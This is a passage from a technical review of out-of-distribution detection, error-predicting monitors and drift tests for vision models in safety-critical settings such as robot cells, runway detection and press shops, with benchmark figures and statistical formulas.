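| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

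The normalised Mahalanobis scores performed best in both comparisons. In the hard test, one of them was the best of the 21 scores for six of eight networks, but the lead was small, and even the best pairing of network and score missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar photographs. *BootOOD* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier benchmarks, where scores added to an already trained model often stop improving once the unfamiliar inputs resemble known classes.

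Krumpl and colleagues got a different ranking with their 56 versions of ResNet-50. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank. But a method that exploits the internal patterns of one kind of network can fail on another. On SwinV2, SCALE had an AUROC of 46.7% in the hard test, which is worse than guessing.

In the ResNet-50 study, the pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of detector alone. The kind of unfamiliar image explained another 34%. Average AUROC rose with model accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, then fell slightly at higher accuracies. An engineer who installs a more accurate model should therefore retest the monitor and set a new threshold. For models with elaborate training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics,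 because those scores vary less.

Detector rankings from photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that had no unfamiliar examples to learn from had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. Distance scores were again the strongest family, but choosing the best one for each setting still gave an average AUROC of only 55.3%. *SABRE* (2026), which deals with choosing a detector on a limited budget, criticises the common assumption that a good benchmark result will hold in use.

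### Why object detectors are harder to monitor

Everything so far has concerned classifiers, which give one answer per image. With an object detector, the usual choice is to score each box.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) computed several of the scores above from the logits or features of each box in the detector's final list. The detector's design limits which scores can be used. Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR give each box its own feature vector, but YOLOv8, a relative of the detectors in the helmet studies, does not, so the researchers could test it only with scores that use its output, such as maximum softmax and energy.

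When a detector misses a person, it draws no box, so the monitor has nothing to score. Common benchmarks leave out these misses because they calculate AUROC and FPR95 from the boxes alone. When Montoya and colleagues ran a detector trained on driving scenes over one standard collection of unfamiliar images, it drew no boxes in 59% of them, so earlier results for that collection covered only about 40% of the images.

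They then measured how many of the unfamiliar objects each method located and flagged. The share was about 14% for objects that resembled the detector's known classes. For very different objects, it was about 3% with scores that used the output and about 9% with scores that used only features. With classifiers, very different inputs are usually easier to flag, but a detector is more likely to leave such objects without a box because it is trained to treat everything outside its classes as background. The test objects belonged to new classes, unlike a worker in an odd posture, but a person whom the detector treats as background is also missing from its list of detections.

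With a lower confidence threshold, the detector would keep more candidate boxes, including some that cover people it now misses. The monitor could then score those boxes, but the detector would also put many more boxes on shadows and pallets.

A monitor could also score the whole image, which works even when the list of boxes is empty, but a small object may have little effect on the score. A distant worker who fills 40 × 100 pixels takes up 0.2% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. If an autoencoder's error were 100 times as high on the worker as elsewhere, the average error over the image would rise by only about a fifth, and a change in lighting could raise it as much. Scoring small patches separately would keep the worker's error from being averaged away. Rozumnyi and colleagues found some evidence for this. Of the seven scores they tried on models that link images with text, only one also used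 separate patches, and it was the best for four of the eight models.

An ensemble of detectors can also flag an empty list of detections. If one detector reports a person and another reports nobody, the software can register the disagreement even though the second detector has nothing to score. This does not help when all the detectors miss the person.

### Monitors that check only the image

An image-quality monitor checks whether a picture is good enough for the model to work, which is simpler than checking whether the scene is familiar. Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025) developed one for agricultural machinery in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*. Their image quality safety model estimates how reliable the perception system is for each image. If the estimate falls below a minimum, the monitor reports that highly automated operation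 is unsafe.

The test set had 1,592 images, which were clear, foggy, over-exposed, or taken through dirt or raindrops. The monitor classified them as safe or unsafe with an accuracy between 97.6% and 98.9%, so it misclassified roughly 18 to 38. Accuracy does not show how many of those were unsafe images classified as safe, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The result is nevertheless encouraging for workplaces with dust, rain or low sun, where the cause of the errors affects most of the image. The monitor also needs no bounding box and no access to the detector. However, it responds only to shifts that reduce image quality, so it would not flag a sharp, well-lit image of a worker in an unfamiliar suit.

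Large pretrained vision models allow a broader check. The developer runs familiar images from the plant through such a model and stores either the resulting feature vectors or their mean and covariance. Each new image is then scored by how far its features are from the stored data. The pretrained model runs alongside the detector, so this works even with a commercial camera whose software is undisclosed.

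Model size alone does not determine how well this works. In the hard test, the best score on DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters, missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar photographs, while the best score on EVA02-L, which has 305 million, missed 65.0%. With only 655 photographs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A separate model also measures familiarity using its own representation of the image, not the detector's. It may represent a person in a fire suit much like any other person, so the monitor would raise no alarm even if the smaller detector missed the worker.

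Models that link images with text can compare a picture with words. In a method called NegLabel, the developer supplies the names of the known classes and a list of other things that might appear. For image x and name t, let a(x, t) = e^(c/0.01), where c is the similarity between the two. The score is the known names' share of the total:

S(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t)).

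With one name on each side, similarities of 0.30 to "person" and 0.27 to "four-legged robot" give a score of 95%. Swapping the two similarities gives 5%.

The results depend heavily on the list of other names. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the FPR95, averaged over eight such models, was 74.6% with names from a general dictionary, 58.6% with 20 close relatives of each known class generated by a language model, and 13.8% with the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The models could therefore tell most of the objects apart if someone had listed them in advance. A plant's safety engineer could probably list many visitors and machines, but an accident may involve something missing from the list.

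### Computing time, memory and access

The table gives the approximate resources needed beyond those for the model itself. The memory figures are based on feature vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers and network weights of two bytes each.

| Method | Access to the model | Extra computing per image | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Confidences | Almost none | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling, energy | Logits | Almost none | Almost none |
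| ODIN | Logits and gradients | About two more passes through the network | Working space for gradients |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Small | About 4 MB, plus 4 KB per class |
| k-nearest neighbours | Features | A search through the stored images | About 4 GB for a million images |
| ViM | Features and logits | Small | Up to about 4 MB |
| Ensemble of five | Outputs of all members, which need separate training | Four more networks | Four more networks |
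| Reconstruction error | None | One more network | One more network |
| Training with outliers | Full access for retraining | Almost none in use | Almost none in use |
| Separate pretrained model | None | One large network | About 0.6 GB for EVA02-L, 13 GB for DINOv3 |

The monitor's computing time matters most when the arm must wait for its result. If one pass through the network takes 30 milliseconds, ODIN's two extra passes add 60 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers about 10 cm. Running four more networks one after another on the same processor adds 120 milliseconds, or about 19 cm. The protective distance must grow by the same amount unless faster hardware or parallel processors offset the delay.

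A small controller may have too little memory for some monitoring methods, however accurate they are. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, tested monitors for a neural network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. The network has so few inputs that a monitor can score the sensor readings directly. They compared the Mahalanobis distance, a simplified version of it, and two methods that estimate how densely the training data fill each region of the input space. The two density methods needed considerably more computing and memory than the others.

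Scholz and colleagues first measured which disturbances the network could tolerate, with 3° as the largest acceptable error, and then looked for monitors that flagged only the others. None fully succeeded. The simplified distance worked best for changes in gain and load and for random noise, the Mahalanobis distance for delayed signals, and a density method for constant offsets. The test was easier than real use because the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each disturbance, and in operation the type of disturbance is not known in advance. They recommend adding simple plausibility checks elsewhere in the system.

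## Do these detectors catch the errors that injure people?

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs protects a worker only if the model's dangerous errors occur on those inputs. The model can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which gives four combinations. The examples below are for a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person approaches.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
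|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A worker in the usual overalls walks past, and the model detects them. | A worker stands at the far edge of the picture, like many people in the training images, and the model misses them. |
| Unfamiliar input | The plant repaints the floor, and the model still detects everyone. | A contractor wears a fire-protection suit, and the model misses them. |

A perfect OOD detector would raise an alarm for everything in the bottom row, so it would stop the arm because the floor had been repainted. It would raise no alarm for the worker at the edge of the picture.

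### Errors on familiar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should instead detect the inputs in the right-hand column, which the model gets wrong. They call these inputs out-of-model-scope, whether or not they are familiar. This category is easier to define than out-of-distribution. When they brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The network's errors at each step can be counted from the labels, but there is no way to say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

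The researchers also calculated how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one easily because they knew which images they had added. They used two kinds of network and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Images from new classes are the most favourable case for the detector, because every answer the network gives on them is wrong. Even for these, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower still for blurred, brightened or pixelated images.

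For a plant, 93% is probably too optimistic, because the figure depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a share π of all images shows new classes, and the model gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of the errors:

π / (π + (1 − π) · e).

With e = 6.3%, unfamiliar images account for 94% of the errors if they make up half of all images, but only 14% if they make up one in 100. A fixed camera in a production hall records mostly familiar scenes, so most of the errors may be on familiar images.

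The ranking of monitors also depends on whether the target is errors or unfamiliar images. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but not the most unfamiliar images. It accepts an input only if its features lie within ranges recorded during training. Leaving out the training images that the network got wrong tightened those ranges and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also uses errors as the target.

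One reply is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. If nobody has tested the model on the repainted floor, its miss rate there is unknown, so an alarm is reasonable until someone tests it.

### Three monitors for aircraft landing

Guérin is also a co-author of *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which tested both targets on an object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The study distinguishes three kinds of monitor:

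- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with written limits.
- An OOD monitor looks only at the image. This one measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks at what the detector computes. This one rejected an image if the values behind a detection fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

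The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. Without a monitor, the detector made an error in 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors, errors got through in 10.5%, so the monitors caught about half of them. The monitors also rejected another 31.1% of the images, on which the detector was right. The table converts the study's figures into error rates among rejected and accepted images.

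| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%, and the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than that. The out-of-model-scope monitor chose its images much better, which supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues. (The study counts a box as wrong if it overlaps the true one by less than 70%, so some of these errors are small.)

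The ranking of the two monitors reversed on damaged images. With the strongest noise, the detector made an error in 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about 6%. According to the study, this is because an out-of-model-scope monitor depends on the same network that the noise disturbs.

However, the OOD monitor did this by rejecting every image, which is the right response to a broken camera. It also rejected every image with medium blur, even though the detector was right on 58% of them. With light frosted blur, it caught only 19% of the errors. The study concludes that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

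### Camera faults in a press shop

In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues from Fraunhofer IAO and Audi looked for camera faults in a car maker's press shop. Their model sorts photographs of pressed parts into normal and faulty. They altered a fifth of their 6,131 photographs, taken with three types of camera, to imitate six faults: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, too little light and too much light.

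The method tests whole batches of photographs. A network reduces each photograph to a list of numbers. For each position in the list, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of values in the training photographs and that in the new batch. If any gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the batch counts as shifted. The limit is stricter for longer lists, because more tests give more chances of a false alarm.

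This test detected all six faults and raised no alarm on unaltered photographs, but it needed at least 600 photographs to detect them all. With 500 overexposed photographs, the p-value was 0.55, and detection requires a value below 0.05.

Collecting 600 frames at ten frames per second takes a minute. Maintenance staff could therefore use the method to detect a failed flash, but it is too slow to stop an arm when a person approaches.

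The test also flagged a batch that contained only faulty parts, and photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Both are real changes, but the classifier might have handled either well. Jin and colleagues leave separating harmful changes from harmless ones to future work.

### What the usual scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the common scores do not reliably measure even whether an input is unfamiliar. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Output-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which of its known classes to choose. An input can come from a very different source than the training data and still pass both tests.

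In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training task hadn't required a feature that separates dogs from cats, so the network produced nearly the same features for both. As a result, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. A network trained only to tell people from vehicles may likewise lack a feature that separates a vehicle from a person crouching in a silver suit.

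The researchers measured how much information the features contain by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult collection, even this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% for the largest model they tested. The ordinary scores did worse because they don't separate the features that matter from those that don't. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

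Modelling the familiar data more accurately does not solve this problem. Suppose a reading averages 0 on familiar inputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A monitor that models the familiar readings exactly gives higher anomaly scores to readings further from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A monitor that gives higher scores only to higher readings reaches 92.1%, because unfamiliar readings are rarely low, which no one could learn from the familiar data alone.

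The paper also describes a problem that may matter more for a robot cell. Engineers try to build models whose answers stay the same when the lighting or the camera changes, but the better they succeed, the less useful those answers are for detecting the change. Trying to correct this through training can make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained a network to be unsure about a set of outliers, its accuracy on images with changed conditions fell by more than 10%.

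Some of this criticism is weaker if the aim is to catch errors. The researchers count it as a failure when a score flags a familiar photograph that contains several objects, but a model may well get such a photograph wrong.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, also found that detectors miss information present in the data. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and detectors fitted only to familiar data did not match it. Labelled examples therefore seem worth having, and the most useful labels for a safety monitor are those that record the model's errors.

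### A monitor trained on missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on such labels to predict when an object detector misses a person. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person, meaning that no predicted box overlapped that person well enough. They labelled all other images safe.

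The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from inside the detector, at three scales that correspond to small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Neither model changes during training. A small additional network combines the detector's three scales and relates them to DINO's description, then turns each description into a list of 64 numbers. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

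s(x) = (e_detector · e_DINO) / (‖e_detector‖ · ‖e_DINO‖).

Training pushes the score up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor accepts an image if the score is above 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.4, so if an unfamiliar image made either description random, the monitor should reject it. Rejection is a sensible default, but it isn't guaranteed, because a trained network's response to an unfamiliar image is not random.

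The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe images in a validation set, and used that threshold in all later tests. The table shows person recall, the percentage of people in accepted images whom the detector found. The six shifted domains are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | COCO | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six shifted domains |
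|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
| DINO features alone, trained with the same labels | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |

On COCO, the OOD scores were barely better than chance at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3%, against 92.9% for the new monitor. This is strong evidence that a detector's misses on ordinary images have little to do with unfamiliarity, at least as these scores measure it.

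The comparison is somewhat unfair because the OOD scores used no examples of failures. Hodge and colleagues note that detectors trained with labels tend to do better but need complete, accurate labels with good coverage. The special comparison of angles contributes little, since an ordinary classifier using both descriptions reached 83.7% on COCO and the same 34.2% on the shifted domains. Most of the gain seems to come from the labels and combining the two models.

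The advantage nearly disappears on the shifted domains, where the monitor's average recall was only 1.4 points above that of k-nearest neighbours. On sketches it did worse than both k-nearest neighbours and ViM. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and new domains, which its own results contradict. The weather images are the most relevant to workplaces, and on these the monitor raised recall by about 5 points.

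The detector can miss a worker even in an image the monitor accepts. The monitor does not change the detector's boxes, and in the images it accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of the people on COCO, 28.6% in bad weather and 65.8% on average across the six domains. Someone standing next to a machine would probably be easier to detect than many of the people in COCO, but a plant would have to measure that.

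A plant would also need to know what share of images the monitor rejects. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report this share, and it does not follow from their results because the 5% applies only to safe images. If the monitor caught 70% of unsafe images, for example, it would reject about 25% of all images when 30% were unsafe and 44% when 60% were unsafe.

Their results do imply that at least two thirds of the people the detector missed were in images that the monitor rejected. The COCO test images show 10,777 people, of whom the detector finds about 6,930 and misses about 3,850. Even if all the people it finds were in accepted images, a recall of 84.5% on those images means they could contain only about 1,270 of the missed people. Rejecting the other images would be a real benefit if the machine responds safely to a rejection. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image it checks,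 and the researchers have not yet studied the delay.

### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

Labels for errors are expensive, so it would be convenient if a monitor could learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows. The same method must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Their main results are:

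- If every combination is allowed, including those in which the two distributions overlap, the task is not learnable.
- If the distributions never overlap, it is still not learnable for a family of models that has a finite VC dimension (a measure of flexibility), can reject any single input, and can accept infinitely many. Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension.
- If the distributions never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, it is learnable with a large enough family of models.
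- If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, and inputs are bounded, it is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one model must come close to the best possible result on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

Overlap is a problem when, for example, the training images include pallets under a tarpaulin and a worker later kneels under a tarpaulin to make a repair. The two scenes can look identical from the ceiling. Whether the monitor should accept or reject the image depends on how often each scene occurs, and the training images cannot be used to estimate how often workers will kneel under tarpaulins.

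Although digital images are finite in number, the third result guarantees nothing for a realistic amount of data, because the number of possible 640 × 480 colour images has more than two million digits.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary with the familiar distribution. However, detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because a monitor can then accept whatever lies close to a stored example and reject the rest. It is also learnable if the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may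 work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

The theory is favourable for detecting a covered lens, which probably produces images far from any familiar one, but not for a worker in a slightly different jacket, whose image is close to familiar ones. These theorems cover the worst case and do not show that a particular monitor will fail in a particular hall. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors.

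### From the benchmark to the next site

A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to performance in a workplace because of how researchers build the benchmark. Most benchmarks combine a familiar collection of images with "unfamiliar" images from another source. *In or Out?* (2023) reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of several popular collections. In two collections, Places and Species, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images checked showed objects from the familiar classes. Detectors lost points for correctly accepting those images.

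The standard benchmark for object detectors has a similar flaw that is more troubling for safety. It counts every detection in the unfamiliar images as a mistake because those images are assumed to contain no familiar objects. Montoya and colleagues found people in the images, although "person" was one of the familiar classes. A monitor therefore scores higher on the benchmark when it rejects a correct box around a person.

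Errors in a benchmark can also make a detector look far worse than it is. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on scanned documents, well below chance. The model had trained on memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, and the detector had used the same memos as examples of familiar data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. This mistake seems uncommon. A test for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair.

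Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that even hand-checked benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other sources, which may differ in style as well as content. A detector can then score well by recognising the source. In a plant, the same camera records familiar and unfamiliar workers, so the detector cannot rely on differences between sources.

Thresholds also depend on the data used to set them. In the landing study, the OOD monitor's thresholds were set at the extremes of four measurements of the training images. If they excluded 1% of those images at each end of each measurement, the monitor could reject at most 8% of them. It rejected 19.1% of the images from new runways. Some of those images were outside the ODD, which may explain part of the increase, but a plant that moves a monitor to a second hall should still expect to set its thresholds again.

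If a network is trained only on images from one hall, a monitor that uses its features might also fail to detect that it is in a different building. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) presents a proof that supervised training on one domain produces features with no information about that domain. When every training image comes from the same hall, information about the hall does not help to tell a person from a vehicle, so training does not lead the network to represent it. The paper's remedy is to use features from a model that has kept such information.

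Real networks probably lose less than the proof implies. In the press shop, features from the trained classifier were enough to detect all six camera faults and the new camera. But features from a network that had not been trained on the parts detected them too, so a plant can run this kind of check without relying on the model it monitors.

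## How is gradual drift noticed and corrected?

Gradual drift can leave each input looking ordinary, so detecting it calls for comparing whole batches of inputs, as the camera check in the press shop did with photographs.

Suppose a camera's images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a monitor raises an alarm for any image more than 30 away from that average. Dust on the lens then lowers the average to 97. The share of images that trigger an alarm rises from 0.27% to 0.40%, which would be easy to miss. But the average of 500 independent images has a standard error of only 10/√500 ≈ 0.45, so a drop of 3 is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

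### Tests that compare two batches

A two-sample test compares a recent batch with a reference batch from a time when the system worked well. For a single measurement such as brightness, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test from the press-shop study. If F(z) is the share of a batch's readings at or below z, the gap that it measures is

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all z.

With n old and m new readings, the gap is significant at the 5% level if

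D > 1.358 · √((n + m) / (n · m)).

With 500 old and 500 new readings, the limit is about 0.086. In the dust example, 44% of the old brightness distribution and 56% of the new one lie below 98.5. This gap of 0.12 is above the limit, so the test would usually detect the dust. With 100 old and 100 new readings, the limit is 0.19, and the test would usually miss the dust.

For an image with many features, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of features, which makes the test stricter. With 32 features, the limit for 500 readings rises from 0.086 to about 0.12.

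The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, such as e^(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

The result is close to zero if the old and new inputs come from the same distribution. To find out how large it can get by chance, the software shuffles the two batches together many times and repeats the calculation each time.

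Another option is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, using half of each batch, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 500 test images, an accuracy above about 54% is significant, and in the dust example the best possible classifier would reach 56%. The images it most confidently classifies as new also give staff a first idea of what has changed.

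In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried such tests on two standard image collections with simulated shifts, such as noise, rotation or the removal of one class. The table gives the share of shifts each test detected, by number of new images.

| Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's class confidences | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
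| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier for old and new data | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

When a change affected only 10% of the images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it in 25% of cases using 100 images and in 66% using 10,000. A few contractors in unfamiliar suits would therefore be hard to detect in a batch, and checking images individually is more likely to detect them.

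Large batches have the opposite problem, because tiny differences become statistically significant. With 5,000 readings on each side, a change of 0.7 in average brightness is enough. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that such tests ignore the model's performance. An alarm is therefore a reason to measure accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the images that the classifier rates as most likely to be new.

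The formulas also assume independent readings, but successive video frames are not independent, so it is better to draw images at random from a week or more of footage. The reference images should come from the same season and work shift as the images being tested. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that old distributions often return with the seasons. A plant that compares December images with a March reference will therefore get an alarm every winter.

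### SafeML

Aslansefat and colleagues proposed *SafeML* in 2020 as a way to use such comparisons during operation. The developer stores the distribution of the training data for each class. In use, the software collects enough unlabelled inputs to compare, then measures their distance from the training data, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The system carries on if the distance is small, and switches to another method or calls a human operator if it is large.

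The method also estimates the model's accuracy from the distance, and some of these estimates were far too high. On one artificial data set, a linear classifier's accuracy fell as low as 51%, while estimates from five distance measures were between 76% and 99%. But for four more accurate classifiers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 4 to 7 points too low.

In a follow-up, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) also found that the alarm threshold depended on several design choices, the procedure assumed particular distributions, and the computation was slow for large data sets. The distances also cover one feature at a time, and averaging them can hide a large change in a single feature.

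Their version replaces the yes-or-no answer with an expected error rate, which they estimate by fitting a curve to batches whose accuracy they know. They tested it on photographs of traffic signs with added fog and frost, in batches of 50, and counted a batch as bad if the network's accuracy on it was below 60%. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the older fixed threshold rejected 89 batches, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97 bad ones. After the researchers retuned that threshold for the new data, it rejected none. The new version rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones.

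That is a large improvement, but a person detector would need a far stricter limit than 60%. The curve also worked less well for disturbances not used to fit it. With a limit of 50%, none of the 11 rejections for fog and frost was wrong, but 5 of the 13 for two kinds of blur were. Farhad and colleagues leave object detection for later work because it has no simple right or wrong answer for each image. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list applications in robotics and wind turbine inspection, and report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. Choosing the threshold remains a challenge, according to *Q-SafeML* (2025).

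### False alarms from repeated tests

A plant that tests for drift every day at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm in 20 days, even if nothing changes. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Sequential methods avoid this buildup of false alarms by accumulating evidence across tests.

The classic one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), from 1954. Let z_t be the drop in brightness on day t, measured in standard deviations of the daily average. The software updates a running sum,

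S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting drop of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average and triggers an alarm after about ten days. If nothing changes and the daily values are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 days.

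CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but over a long enough time one is certain. Conformal test martingales give a stronger guarantee, which is easiest to understand as a bet. The software starts with a capital of M = 1. For each new image it computes p_t, the share of reference images that are at least as dark. If nothing has changed, p_t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing the image, the software chooses a stake η_t between −2 and 2, and its capital becomes

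M_t = M_(t−1) · (1 + η_t · (p_t − ½)).

No choice of stakes increases M on average while p_t is uniform. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then implies that the probability of M ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, so a plant that sets its alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. M grows quickly once the images get darker. If p_t were 0.25 every time and the stake were −1, M would grow by 25% with each image and pass 20 at the fourteenth.

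In the original method, every new image joins the reference data. After a change, the reference fills up with dusty images, so later dusty images look normal. Recent versions keep the reference fixed, but a fixed sample only approximates the true distribution, and betting on its errors could produce false alarms. Shaer and colleagues solved this in 2026 by deducting a small amount from every bet. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probabilities of the next image's rank from the ranks before it.

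The fee can shrink the capital during a long quiet period, which makes late changes harder to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the starting capital among many bettors and lets a new one begin at every step, so that one always enters just after the change with its full share. After 8,000 clean photographs, this method needed a median of 51 heavily corrupted ones to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. The paper also proves that any monitor with this kind of lifetime guarantee must get somewhat slower to detect a change as the quiet period gets longer.

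Those photographs were independent, unlike video frames. If a plant used one image every ten minutes to reduce the dependence, collecting 51 images would take eight and a half hours. That is soon enough to detect a dirty lens, provided that dirt on the lens changes the monitored score.

A martingale on the inputs also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines an input monitor with an error monitor that uses the correct answers. When the input monitor detects a change, the method reweights its older data to resemble the new inputs, and the error monitor raises an alarm only if the new errors still don't match the reweighted data. An alarm without a change in the inputs points to a concept shift. With the false-alarm probability set at 1%, the method detected concept shifts in three data sets after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared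 with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks an error rate directly. But it needs the correct answer for every observation, which a camera in a production hall doesn't supply.

### Why some labelled checks are necessary

A monitor without labels can only calculate some function g(x) of the inputs, such as brightness, confidence or the disagreement between two models. In a pure concept shift, the correct labels for the inputs change but the input distribution p(x) does not, so the distribution of g(x) stays the same whatever g is. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such shifts, and every label-free measure changed by exactly zero. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. The ageing gas sensor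 is a practical example of this problem.

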